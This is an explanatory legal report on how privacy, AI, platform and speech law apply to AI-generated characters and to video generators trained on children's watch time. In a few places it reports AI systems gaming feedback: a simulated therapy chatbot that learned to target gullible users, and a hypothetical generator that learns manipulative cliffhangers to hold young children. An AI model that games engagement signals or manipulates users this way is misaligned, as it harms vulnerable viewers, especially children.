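The US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, cover virtual influencers because their definition of an endorser includes one that only appears to be a person. A brand that pays for a character's recommendation must therefore make sure viewers know about the payment. Under the Guides, a practice acceptable in advertising to adults may be questionable in advertising to children. The Guides have no general requirement to disclose that a character is artificial, although a separate rule in force since October 2024 bans testimonials that present an invented customer as real.

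Other places have gone further on artificial people. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Disclose payment? | Disclose that the persona is artificial? | Disclose how reactions shape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Endorsement Guides, revised 2023 | Yes | No general duty | No |
| Advertising Standards Council of India's influencer guidelines, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026 | No | Yes, in advertisements | No |
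| EU AI Act, Article 50, in force since August 2026 | No | In some cases | No |

The EU's rules depend on how the character works. Since 2 August 2026, companies whose AI systems talk to people have had to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the AI Act's preamble, a company should also take age into account if it intends the system for a vulnerable group. This could matter for a talking cartoon animal, because a four-year-old might not recognize it as software, even though an adult would.

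Users of AI tools must also label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and could pass as authentic. Bloo probably looks too much like a cartoon to qualify. Janie is harder to classify because she resembled no particular person, but Moore started from a photograph of a real dormitory room. Companies that supply generators must separately mark their output in a way that software can detect. An amendment agreed in May 2026 gave suppliers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply.

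Enforcement can also miss that a video is AI-generated, which matters more than an undisclosed advertisement. TikTok warned Moore that one of her videos appeared to contain such an advertisement, although the sponsorship was a joke about an invented shop. Of the 20 videos of an invented student, 12 had no AI label.

### Does disclosure affect tuning?

An AI label could help a teenager decide whom to trust, but it would probably do little to change which version of a character the maker chooses. Suppose a calm post brings 10,000 followers back the next day and a tearful one brings back 15,000. If a label reduces both numbers by 20 percent, they become 8,000 and 12,000. The tearful post still brings back 50 percent more followers, so a maker who wants return visits will still choose the tearful version.

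The label would change that choice only if it put people off the tearful post much more than the calm one. If the calm post lost no returning followers, the tearful one would have to lose more than a third of its own. A more specific notice might have this effect, such as one telling followers that the character cries often because crying brings them back. Nobody seems to have tested such a notice on teenagers, and preschoolers couldn't read it.

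Privacy law can require companies to explain why they collect data, and Europe's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations. Neither requires a notice beside a character when its personality has been changed to keep viewers watching. Limits on what the character may do, such as the topic restrictions Meta plans for teenagers, address tuning more directly because they apply regardless of the engagement numbers.

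Tuning on audience feedback can work against disclosure. When a viewer commented on how sharp Janie's video looked, Moore used the comment to make the next video more convincing. A company could also tune the disclosure label by testing several positions and wordings and keeping whichever lost the fewest viewers.

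## May children's reactions be used to train a generator?

Privacy law applies earlier in the loop than an AI label does, because it limits which reactions a company may record and what it may do with them. Suppose an eleven-year-old watches a clip about a haunted school for 48 seconds and one about a rabbit for 9 seconds. The platform logs her tablet's device number, each clip's number and how long she watched. At the end of the month, it trains a reward model on millions of such entries, then uses that model to train a video generator.

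In the United States, the platform may train a generator on children's reactions if a parent agrees, and it has an arguable case for doing so without asking. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the training would be harder to justify. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on a generator trained this way, so the answer depends on how more general rules apply.

### What COPPA covers

The main American law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, which protects children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) sets out the detailed requirements. The amended rule took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

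A company's duties depend on its audience. If a service, or part of one, targets children, the company must generally treat everyone who uses it as a child. Evidence that it targets children can include animated characters, music, advertising and the age of the actual audience. A company that runs a general-audience service has duties only once it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's data, and it does not have to investigate visitors' ages. If a service appeals to children without mainly targeting them, the company can ask visitors how old they are and protect only those who say they are under 13. If the eleven-year-old tells such a service that she is 13 or older, she will probably lose her protection.

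The log contains personal information even though she has not told the platform her name. The rule's definition includes any lasting identifier that can recognize a user over time and across services, such as a device number or an IP address. It also includes information about a child that a company collects from her online and combines with an identifier, which covers the 48 seconds she spent with the haunted school. "Collection" includes passive tracking, so she doesn't have to type anything.

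The platform must therefore normally notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before it collects or uses the log. A parent might confirm consent with a credit card or by matching their face to an identity document. If the platform has explained that it will train the generator on the log and the parent has given this consent, COPPA does not forbid the training.

### Can the platform skip the parent?

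COPPA has an exception for "support for the internal operations" of a service. A company may collect a persistent identifier without parental consent if it collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only for certain necessary activities, such as analysing how the service works and personalizing its content. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission clarified that these activities also include product improvement. A platform could argue that making a generator's clips hold viewers for longer is product improvement.

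There are several objections to this. The platform could run without the generator, so the training may not be "necessary". The exception forbids using the data for any other purpose, which would probably rule out licensing the finished generator to advertisers. It also forbids building a profile of a specific individual. The platform could avoid that when it trains on pooled entries, but less easily when it makes clips for this particular girl.

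The exception also allows an identifier and "no other personal information", yet the child's watch time becomes personal information as soon as the platform attaches it to her device number. Read literally, the exception would exclude the log and most of the personalization that it expressly permits, so a court would probably look for a less literal reading. Some companies asked the agency to exempt information that they combine with an identifier solely for internal operations, but the agency kept the old wording.

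The platform has a reasonable case for training on pooled entries to improve its own service, but a much weaker one for anything beyond that. It would have to describe in its privacy notice how it uses identifiers, but only in general terms, so a parent could read the whole notice without learning that the platform trains a generator on watch time.

### What the regulator decided about AI and engagement

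The amended rule requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Federal Trade Commission said that disclosures to "train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. Before the platform could sell the girl's log to an AI laboratory, her parent would have to consent to that disclosure specifically, and could refuse without her losing access to the service.

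This statement concerns disclosure to others, not training within the company. It might not cover a contractor either, because a firm that only supports the platform's internal operations, and uses the data for nothing else, does not count as a third party. Whether the contractor needs separate consent therefore depends on whether training a generator counts as internal operations, which is still uncertain.

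The agency came closer to restricting engagement itself in 2024, when it proposed barring companies that relied on the exception from using identifiers in "processes that encourage or prompt use" of a service. Supporters argued that young children are especially bad at resisting such prompts. Google replied that COPPA's objectives had nothing to do with children's engagement, and others pointed out that the proposed ban could cover homework reminders or a notice that it was a child's turn in a chess game.

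The agency dropped the proposal as too broad. It also declined to limit personalization to choices users make themselves. A group of state attorneys general had asked it to exclude personalization based on what users "search, purchase, and watch". That exclusion would have covered the haunted-school clip directly. The agency said it was still concerned about techniques that keep children online longer, and might still pursue harmful ones under its general power against unfair practices.

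The new limits on keeping data have a similar weakness. A company may not keep children's data indefinitely and must publish a timetable for deleting it. The advocacy group Mental Health America hoped the draft would stop platforms from using children's data to optimize harmful design features. But the agency removed the words "and not for a secondary purpose" from the final version, explaining that companies could list product improvement and personalization among their purposes.

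Deleting the log on time would not undo the training either. The rule defines deletion as making personal information impossible to retrieve in the normal course of business. The girl's 48 seconds would have slightly influenced what the generator makes, but nobody could normally retrieve them from its parameters.

### Bills to protect teenagers

When the girl turns 13, COPPA will stop covering new data that platforms collect from her. Both chambers of Congress have passed legislation to change this, but the bills' terms differ.

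| | Ages covered | When a platform is responsible for knowing a user's age |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA now | Under 13 | Actual knowledge |
| COPPA 2.0, passed by the Senate on 5 March 2026 | Under 13, and teenagers from 13 to 16 | Actual knowledge, or knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances |
| KIDS Act, passed by the House on 29 June 2026 | Under 14, and teenagers from 14 to 17 | Includes cases where it "should have known" |

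The Senate bill would let teenagers consent for themselves, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House bill would also ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*.

The House passed its bill 267 to 117, but some senators oppose it because they consider its separate safety provisions too weak, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four rival bills on addictive design and chatbots in early August. Neither privacy bill had become law by then.

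For the eleven-year-old, the change in the knowledge standard matters more than the change in ages. A platform whose own software predicts that she is about eleven could hardly argue that it had no reason to know. But Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that such a standard would push services to collect more information about everyone's age, including adults', through means such as identity documents and facial scans. That is a serious drawback for a privacy law.

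### Lawful grounds in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, a company needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data, whatever the person's age. For training a generator, the realistic options are consent and "legitimate interests".

If a platform relies on consent, it must get that consent from a parent when the child is under 16, though each EU country may lower the age to as little as 13. The age is 16 in Germany, 15 in France and 13 in the UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. These ages apply only to consent and do not set a general minimum age for using someone's data.

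To rely on legitimate interests, the platform must have a genuine interest, show that the training is necessary for it, and show that the girl's interests do not outweigh it. Under the GDPR, companies must take particular care with this last step when the person is a child. The platform would also struggle to show that it needed her individual log if it could train almost as good a generator on adults' data or on anonymous totals.

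In 2023, Europe's highest court ruled on Meta's practice of combining Facebook users' data with data from other websites and apps. The court doubted that improving the product could outweigh users' interests in that case, particularly if the user was a child. This is almost the opposite of the American position, in which product improvement can be a reason not to ask a parent. The judgment does not settle the present example, because recording watch time on one platform is less intrusive than tracking users across the web.

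European law does not generally forbid training AI on personal data without consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests could justify it in some cases. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. But an eleven-year-old who lingers on a frightening clip probably does not expect that reaction to be used to make the next one, whereas people who post publicly may expect strangers to read what they wrote.

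### Profiling and advertising

Profiling means automatically using personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as their interests. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and its preamble says such decisions should not concern a child, but it does not ban profiling children outright. Choosing a child's next cartoon probably isn't significant in the way that refusing someone a loan clearly is, although a thousand such choices together might be.

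The Digital Services Act has a firmer rule for advertising. Since February 2024, online platforms in the EU may not show a user advertisements based on profiling with their personal data when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The ban has no exception for parental consent, but it exempts most small companies. Researchers have begun to audit how TikTok profiles minors in practice.

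In the EU, a platform with a system like Kuaishou's could not lawfully show the girl a personalized advertisement once it knew she was a minor. But this ban covers only the display of paid promotion. It does not restrict what the platform trains on, and the platform could still generate a haunted-school cartoon to match her interests if nobody had paid to promote anything in it.

### The UK's rule on detrimental use

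The UK's Children's Code addresses the purpose of the training more directly. It sets fifteen standards from the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's privacy regulator, for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. One standard tells companies not to use children's data in ways that "have been shown to be detrimental to their wellbeing", or that go against official advice or industry codes. The accompanying guidance on features that keep children engaged tells companies not to use personal data to give children an incentive to keep playing. Another standard requires companies to switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to.

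Training a generator to keep an eleven-year-old watching longer seems to conflict with the spirit of the code. It is less clear whether this breaks the standard on detrimental use, because nobody has tested such a generator on children. A company could fairly argue that its use of the data has not "been shown" to harm anyone. The regulator could answer that the guidance recommends caution where the evidence is uncertain, and that other uses of data to prolong play are already discouraged.

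Courts and the regulator must take the code into account when they apply the UK's data protection law, though the code is not itself a law. It gives the regulator a good basis for asking the platform to justify the training, but does not guarantee that the regulator would win.

### Deleting the generator

If the platform unlawfully trained its generator on the girl's log, it would still benefit from that training after deleting the log. American regulators have therefore sometimes required companies to delete the resulting models as well as the data.

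The main children's case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that WW and Kurbo had marketed the app to children as young as eight and collected their data without parents' permission. A 2022 settlement required the companies to pay $1.5 million, delete the data, and destroy any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with it. Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Settles with Weight Watchers in First Children's Privacy Case* (2022) calls this the first children's privacy case to require the deletion of algorithms. The agency had used the same remedy a year earlier against Everalbum, a photo app.

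It is not clear that WW had to destroy anything important. A commentary on JD Supra noted that nothing indicated which algorithms, if any, the order would affect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warned that algorithm deletion could become a standard penalty even where algorithms were not the real issue.

Two cases from 2023 are closer to the example. Edmodo, an education platform, had to delete models it had developed with children's data without proper permission. Amazon had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant, which were useful for training the software to understand children. It agreed to pay $25 million and not to create or improve its products with recordings that people had asked it to delete. No such order appears to have been directed at a video generator. The European Data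 Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that regulators could order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model if milder measures would not be enough.

The phrase "in whole or in part" could make the American remedy severe. If children supplied 3 percent of the watch times, the company would have to delete the whole reward model. It would probably have to delete the generator too, since it had used the reward model to develop it. The phrase does not obviously cover clips the generator had already made, or a second generator that learned by imitating those clips.

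How much a deletion order would hurt a platform depends on where the data entered the system. Suppose the platform spent $40 million training a generator on ordinary videos and $500,000 tuning it on watch time. If it had saved the original version, it could comply by restoring that version, and would lose only the $500,000 and whatever advantage the tuning had brought. In ByteDance's and Kuaishou's systems, feedback does not train the underlying video generator, so an order might not affect the most expensive part. Deletion is still a better deterrent than a small fine, but regulators would need detailed training records to enforce it.

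### Loops that privacy law misses

The platform could avoid many of these rules by training on aggregate figures. Suppose it records only that the haunted-school clip held 5,000 children for an average of 31 seconds, which identifies nobody. The platform would briefly need individual data to calculate that average, but COPPA's exception covers statistical reporting, and European regulators would find this brief use easier to accept than training on individual logs. Aggregate figures are also enough to train a reward model, as ByteDance's system shows.

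Training on totals gives children some protection. A generator that receives no information about its viewers cannot learn to single out the children who are easiest to frighten, as the chatbot in the therapy experiment singled out gullible users. But the platform could generate both gentle and frightening clips and let its ordinary ranking system find the children who keep watching the frightening ones.

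Another gap arises when a platform doesn't know a user's age. If the eleven-year-old uses a general-audience app without logging in, an American platform can treat her entries like anyone else's until it actually knows her age. The UK's code is stricter. It expects a company either to establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or to apply the code's standards to everyone.

Shared family accounts make it even harder to keep children's reactions out of the training data. Suppose 10 percent of the accounts registered to adults are also used by a child, who does a quarter of the watching. If all accounts are used about equally, 2.5 percent of the "adult" training data comes from children, or 25 million views in every billion. One practical solution is to base protection on the video rather than the account. Since its 2019 settlement with American regulators, YouTube has treated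 anyone who watches a video marked as made for kids as a child for data purposes. This would protect a child watching a nursery rhyme on her mother's account, but not one watching a *Minecraft* video that its maker had marked as meant for everyone.

Parental consent is also an imperfect safeguard, because it affects children whose parents did not give it. If enough parents agree, the platform can train the generator on their children's data and show the results to other children too. A parent who refuses keeps her daughter's data out of training but has no say over what the generator learns from other children.

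Finally, the platform could train only on adults, after removing every child's data, verifying the age of everyone who remained, and obtaining any consent it needed. The generator might still learn that sudden noises and unfinished stories keep people watching, and the platform could then show its clips to the eleven-year-old. The training would not have broken any privacy law, since none of the data came from a child. Whether the platform may show her those clips depends on the rules for the product.

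## When is content built to hold children unlawful?

No law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States seems to deal specifically with video generators tuned to hold children's attention. Platforms that show these generators' videos to children must still follow broader rules on manipulation, child safety, feeds and minimum ages. Under those rules, making cartoons that children find hard to stop watching is usually lawful. The clearest exception is in the EU, which bans using AI to exploit children's immaturity in a way that is likely to cause them significant harm.

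Much of this law is written for platforms that only host videos made by their users. A platform that generates its own videos can therefore fall outside some of the rules, but it also loses some legal protections, especially in the United States.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Two bans in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, could apply to a generator tuned on children's watch time. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. The table gives their key wording, which for the second ban comes from the law firm Wiggin.

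| What a regulator must show | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | "subliminal" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Exploiting vulnerabilities people have "due to their age", disability or social or economic situation |
| Effect | "materially distorting the behaviour" of people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | "materially distorting the behaviour" of someone in the vulnerable group |
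| Harm | Causing "significant harm", or being reasonably likely to | The same |

Suppose a generator trained on watch time learns to end every episode with a puppy in danger, because four-year-olds then stay for the next one. The method would probably be the easiest part for a regulator to establish, because under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a technique can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulation because training on human feedback can be "gamed", as happened with the simulated therapy chatbot.

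The company would have a defence if the manipulation was "merely incidental" and it had taken suitable precautions. It could also point out that cliffhangers are much older than AI. Its case would be weaker if the generator had identified the most easily frightened children and made their episodes more frightening than everyone else's.

The effect on behaviour has to be substantial. An increase in average viewing from 30 minutes a day to 32 because of the puppy would hardly count as material distortion, but it might count if children went from 30 minutes to 90 and screamed when a parent took the tablet away. The regulator would normally consider an average member of the targeted group, so an average four-year-old rather than an average adult. For highly personalized manipulation, the Commission also allows the regulator to consider a particular person. This could cover a generator that harmed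 2 percent of children while the average across all children looked normal.

The manipulation ban fits preschoolers awkwardly because it requires the system to impair informed decision-making, and a four-year-old makes few informed decisions about what to watch. The vulnerability ban requires only that the system take advantage of her age and materially distort what she does. Either ban could apply to a fifteen-year-old who had meant to go to bed but kept watching.

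Significant harm would be the hardest element to prove. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly, and that a regulator can act before harm appears if it is reasonably likely. But nobody has tested a generator like this on children, and the television experiments mostly found small, brief effects. A regulator would probably need the company's own data. If, for example, the logs showed that a new version had doubled the number of six-year-olds watching after eleven at night, harm would be much easier to argue.

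The Commission's closest example is a game that uses AI to monitor children and gives them personalized rewards through "addictive reinforcement loops". Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI EU Commission guidance* lists addiction, health problems, poor school results and social difficulties as the possible harms. A feed that generates the next cartoon from the child's reactions to the last one is fairly similar. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the more obvious case of a toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges.

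However, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the AI Act's highest fines. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* notes that AI toys, games and learning apps that generally benefit children remain lawful. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, and no court seems to have decided a case about a children's video generator.

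The maximum fine for breaking the bans is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone affected can complain to them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this system as "highly fragmented and decentralized". The bans cover selling and using the generator, so a company that trained one but never released it would not break them.

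### The EU's duty to protect minors

The Digital Services Act covers a wider range of harms than the AI Act. Since 2024, Article 28 has required online platforms that minors can use to take proportionate measures to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security". The smallest companies are exempt. Because this wording is vague, the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines in July 2025. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the guidelines advise platforms to adjust recommendations to reduce harmful content and to switch off by default features that contribute to excessive use. The guidelines are not binding, so a platform can try to show that other measures protect children equally well.

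The largest platforms, such as TikTok and Instagram, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" to minors under Articles 34 and 35. These risks can come from any of a platform's algorithms, which should include a generator. The Commission has used these articles against addictive design, although the term does not appear in the Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law with infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called these findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A fine could reach 6 percent of ByteDance's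 global turnover, or about $11 billion if the company had the $186 billion in annual revenue it reportedly hoped for.

A second preliminary finding, on 6 November, is more relevant to a generator tuned on engagement. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want. TikTok rejects these findings too. Officials told journalists that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in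 harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

If the Commission confirms this finding, TikTok would struggle to defend using watch time to make children's videos, because it could not rely on watch time to choose them. But the finding depends on what TikTok recommended and how badly it assessed the risks, so it would not automatically make watch time an unlawful training target for every company.

The Act also has a gap, because Article 28 applies only to online platforms, which store and spread material that users provide. YouTube would still be covered if it added its own generated cartoons to the feed, but an app that showed only cartoons its owner had generated probably would not be. The EU's older directive on audiovisual media might cover such an app, since it applies to video services as well as television. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that this directive sets minimum rules for material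 that could harm minors and leaves each country to write its own law. Such rules are much better suited to violent cartoons than to harmless-looking ones that a child cannot stop watching.

### What the EU has proposed

Two EU bills could clarify the law. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), they are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet, and the European Parliament and the member states may change both.

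The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would make parts of the 2025 guidelines binding. Article 9 would bar social media and video-sharing platforms from using designs and practices intended or likely to make minors use the platforms compulsively or too much. Galissaire lists examples including autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and notifications that prompt children to return. The protections would apply by default unless the company had established that a user was over 18.

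This would remove the need to prove significant harm. A regulator could object to the puppy cartoons because they were likely to make children watch excessively. The company could reply that Article 9 covers the platform's features, not its stories. Dreyer's analysis gives this some support, since he finds that the bill deals almost entirely with the design of services. But training a generator on watch time is arguably a design decision, whatever stories it produces.

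The bill would also cover AI characters. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Fines could reach 6 percent, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*. Marsh (2026), in *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*, criticizes the Commission for rushing the proposal and for shortcomings in its analysis of the likely effects, but does not oppose limits on children's access.

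The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. That law already prohibits unfair practices that lead consumers to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The new text would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A misleading hook could then be unfair even if the child never bought anything. The Commission estimates that the bill would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, a figure that includes the value of lost time.

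The bill would apply to every business that deals with consumers, so it could close the gap for an app that shows only its owner's cartoons. It would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A "next episode" button would be part of an interface, but a cartoon probably would not, so the ban might cover how the app presents a cartoon but not the cartoon itself. The general rule against unfair practices might still cover the cartoon.

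The bill would let users switch off addictive features (Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*). Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the bill leaves too much responsibility with users. This objection is especially strong for small children, who are unlikely to look for a switch that ends their cartoon. It is also hard to see what the switch would do if the addictive feature were the story itself. To offer a switch, the company would have to keep a second generator that it had not trained on watch time. If the bill passes, it would not apply until a year after it enters into force.

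### The UK's children's codes

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use must protect them from particular kinds of content. The children's codes, which the regulator Ofcom has enforced since July 2025, require companies to keep children from seeing pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to limit their exposure to bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts. Platforms' recommendation systems must filter such content out of children's feeds. Fines can reach £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

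Ofcom confirmed in November 2024 that the Act treats an AI-made video shared by a user like any other video the user might share. An AI cartoon of a potato being sawn in half is therefore treated the same as a hand-drawn one. However, a dull but compulsive nursery rhyme falls into none of the listed categories.

The Act has a catch-all category for content that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". In applying it, Ofcom would face much the same lack of evidence as a European regulator would under the AI Act. Companies must also consider how features such as autoplay affect how much time children spend on a service, and whether this increases the risk of harm, but the Act does not directly oblige them to reduce heavy use.

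The Act's duties mostly concern content from users. If a teenager asks a platform's generator for a video and posts the result, the Act applies. If the platform generates the video and puts it in the feed itself, as Kuaishou does with advertisements, most of the duties probably do not apply to that video. The Children's Code, which covers data use, might then be more useful because it applies no matter who made the video.

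### American laws on feeds and chatbots

California and New York have passed laws against "addictive feeds" for minors. California's law bars a platform from using information about a minor or their device to choose what appears in their feed, unless a parent consents. Children can still search for videos and follow particular creators. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block the law's main rule on feeds but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes by default. New York passed its law in 2024, but it does not take effect until 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules, which were still a proposal in September 2025.

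Both laws define an addictive feed as one made up of media "generated or shared by users". The legislators probably had Instagram and TikTok in mind. Read literally, the definition excludes a feed in which the platform generates every video, even if it bases them on the child's viewing history. It would still cover a feed that mixes generated videos with users' videos. A court might avoid this odd result by treating a child who prompts the generator as the user who generated the video, but that reasoning would not apply to videos the system creates without a prompt.

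Laws on companion chatbots cover software that generates its own words. Since January 2026, California has required companies that know a user is a minor to tell the user they are talking to AI and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Companies must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content for minors and have a procedure for users who mention suicide. An early version of the bill also restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines, but legislators removed this before the bill passed.

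Under this law, a cartoon dog that talks with a child for hours could be a companion chatbot, but one that only appears in videos could not, even if a company had tuned it much more carefully to keep the child watching.

### Is a generated cartoon protected speech?

American platforms usually defend themselves with two arguments. One is that their feeds are speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government restriction. The other is that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects them from liability for "information provided by another information content provider", such as a user's video.

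If choosing videos for a feed is the platform's own speech, the platform has a harder time claiming that the feed is only somebody else's information. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her daughter died attempting a strangulation challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. The appeals court did not let TikTok rely on Section 230, because TikTok had recommended videos that the girl had not looked for. Leah Plunkett, who studies young people's digital privacy at Harvard Law School, told Harvard Law Today that the decision was probably not the final word. In February 2025, another appeals court reached the opposite result about Facebook's recommendations.

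In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices under its own content standards as protected expression, but it did not decide whether algorithms that respond only to how users behave are also protected. A ranking algorithm that shows whatever children watch longest might not express any opinion of the company's. The court that considered California's feed law relied partly on this uncertainty.

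The position changes when the platform makes the video.

| Who makes the video | Does Section 230 protect the platform? | Is the video protected speech? |
|---|---|---|
| A user, with a camera | Usually, but courts disagree about recommendations | Usually, as the user's speech |
| A user, with the platform's generator | Doubtful, because the platform helped create it | Probably, but it is unclear whose speech it is |
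| The platform, without being asked | Probably not | Probably, if courts treat it like other cartoons |

Section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. During Supreme Court arguments in a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes poetry goes beyond choosing other people's content and would not be protected. His remark was not a ruling, but it fits the text of the law. A platform that had generated the strangulation video itself would have had much more trouble claiming that somebody else provided it.

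The platform could still raise a First Amendment defense. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. It held that games are protected speech and that the state's research showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. A law against frightening cartoons would face the same objections, and the evidence about AI-made cartoons is even thinner.

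A state would probably do better to regulate how companies tune their generators than what happens in the cartoons. A rule against training generators on children's watch time would apply regardless of what the cartoons show. Companies would argue that it still restricts speech, much as a rule against testing films on audiences would. They might win if the rule also covered harmless uses of that data, such as finding out that an alphabet song bored children.

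AI output may also not be speech at all if no person chose the words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a case, that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The case was about a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. The judge allowed several claims to continue that treated the app as a defective product. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision. A company that wrote a script and used a generator only to draw it would have a much stronger argument that its content is speech.

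### Verdicts and settlements

Many American lawsuits avoid the argument over content by challenging the design of the apps. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The companies said they would appeal. Negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care, so the plaintiff did not need a special law on addictive feeds. The case concerned features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which work the same way whatever the videos contain. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, mainly over its claims about children's safety.

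A parent could similarly argue that a company trained its generator on watch time, saw in its A/B tests that children were sleeping less, and released it anyway. The company would reply that she was really complaining about the cartoons, and courts have usually been reluctant to treat stories as defective products. She would also have to show that the generator caused her child's problems, which is difficult when the child also uses several other apps. These verdicts make her case more plausible but do not decide it.

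On 26 August 2026, Meta announced in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* that it had reached an agreement with 51 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta presented the agreement as support for teenagers and parents, and called on TikTok and YouTube to join. Such agreements can change an app faster than a trial can, but they bind only the companies that sign them and do not establish what the law requires of anyone else.

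### Minimum ages, and China's approach

Some governments have decided to keep children off certain services instead of judging what is on them. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The UK has also announced restrictions for under-16s (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*). France, Spain and Turkey have introduced or planned limits (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

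The EU's KIDS Act would limit children under 13 to video services for younger children, under a guardian's control. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a supervised "mini account" for up to an hour a day, and those 15 and over could open their own accounts. The European Parliament took a stricter position in a non-binding resolution in November 2025, which called for a minimum age of 16 unless a parent consents and a ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

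Age limits could reduce teenagers' exposure considerably if platforms enforce them well. They do less for four-year-olds, who rarely have accounts. In Australia, young children can still watch YouTube without logging in or on a parent's account, and the law does not cover YouTube Kids. Age limits also do not change the generator. If developers keep training it on watch time, its videos will be no better for these children when they turn 16.

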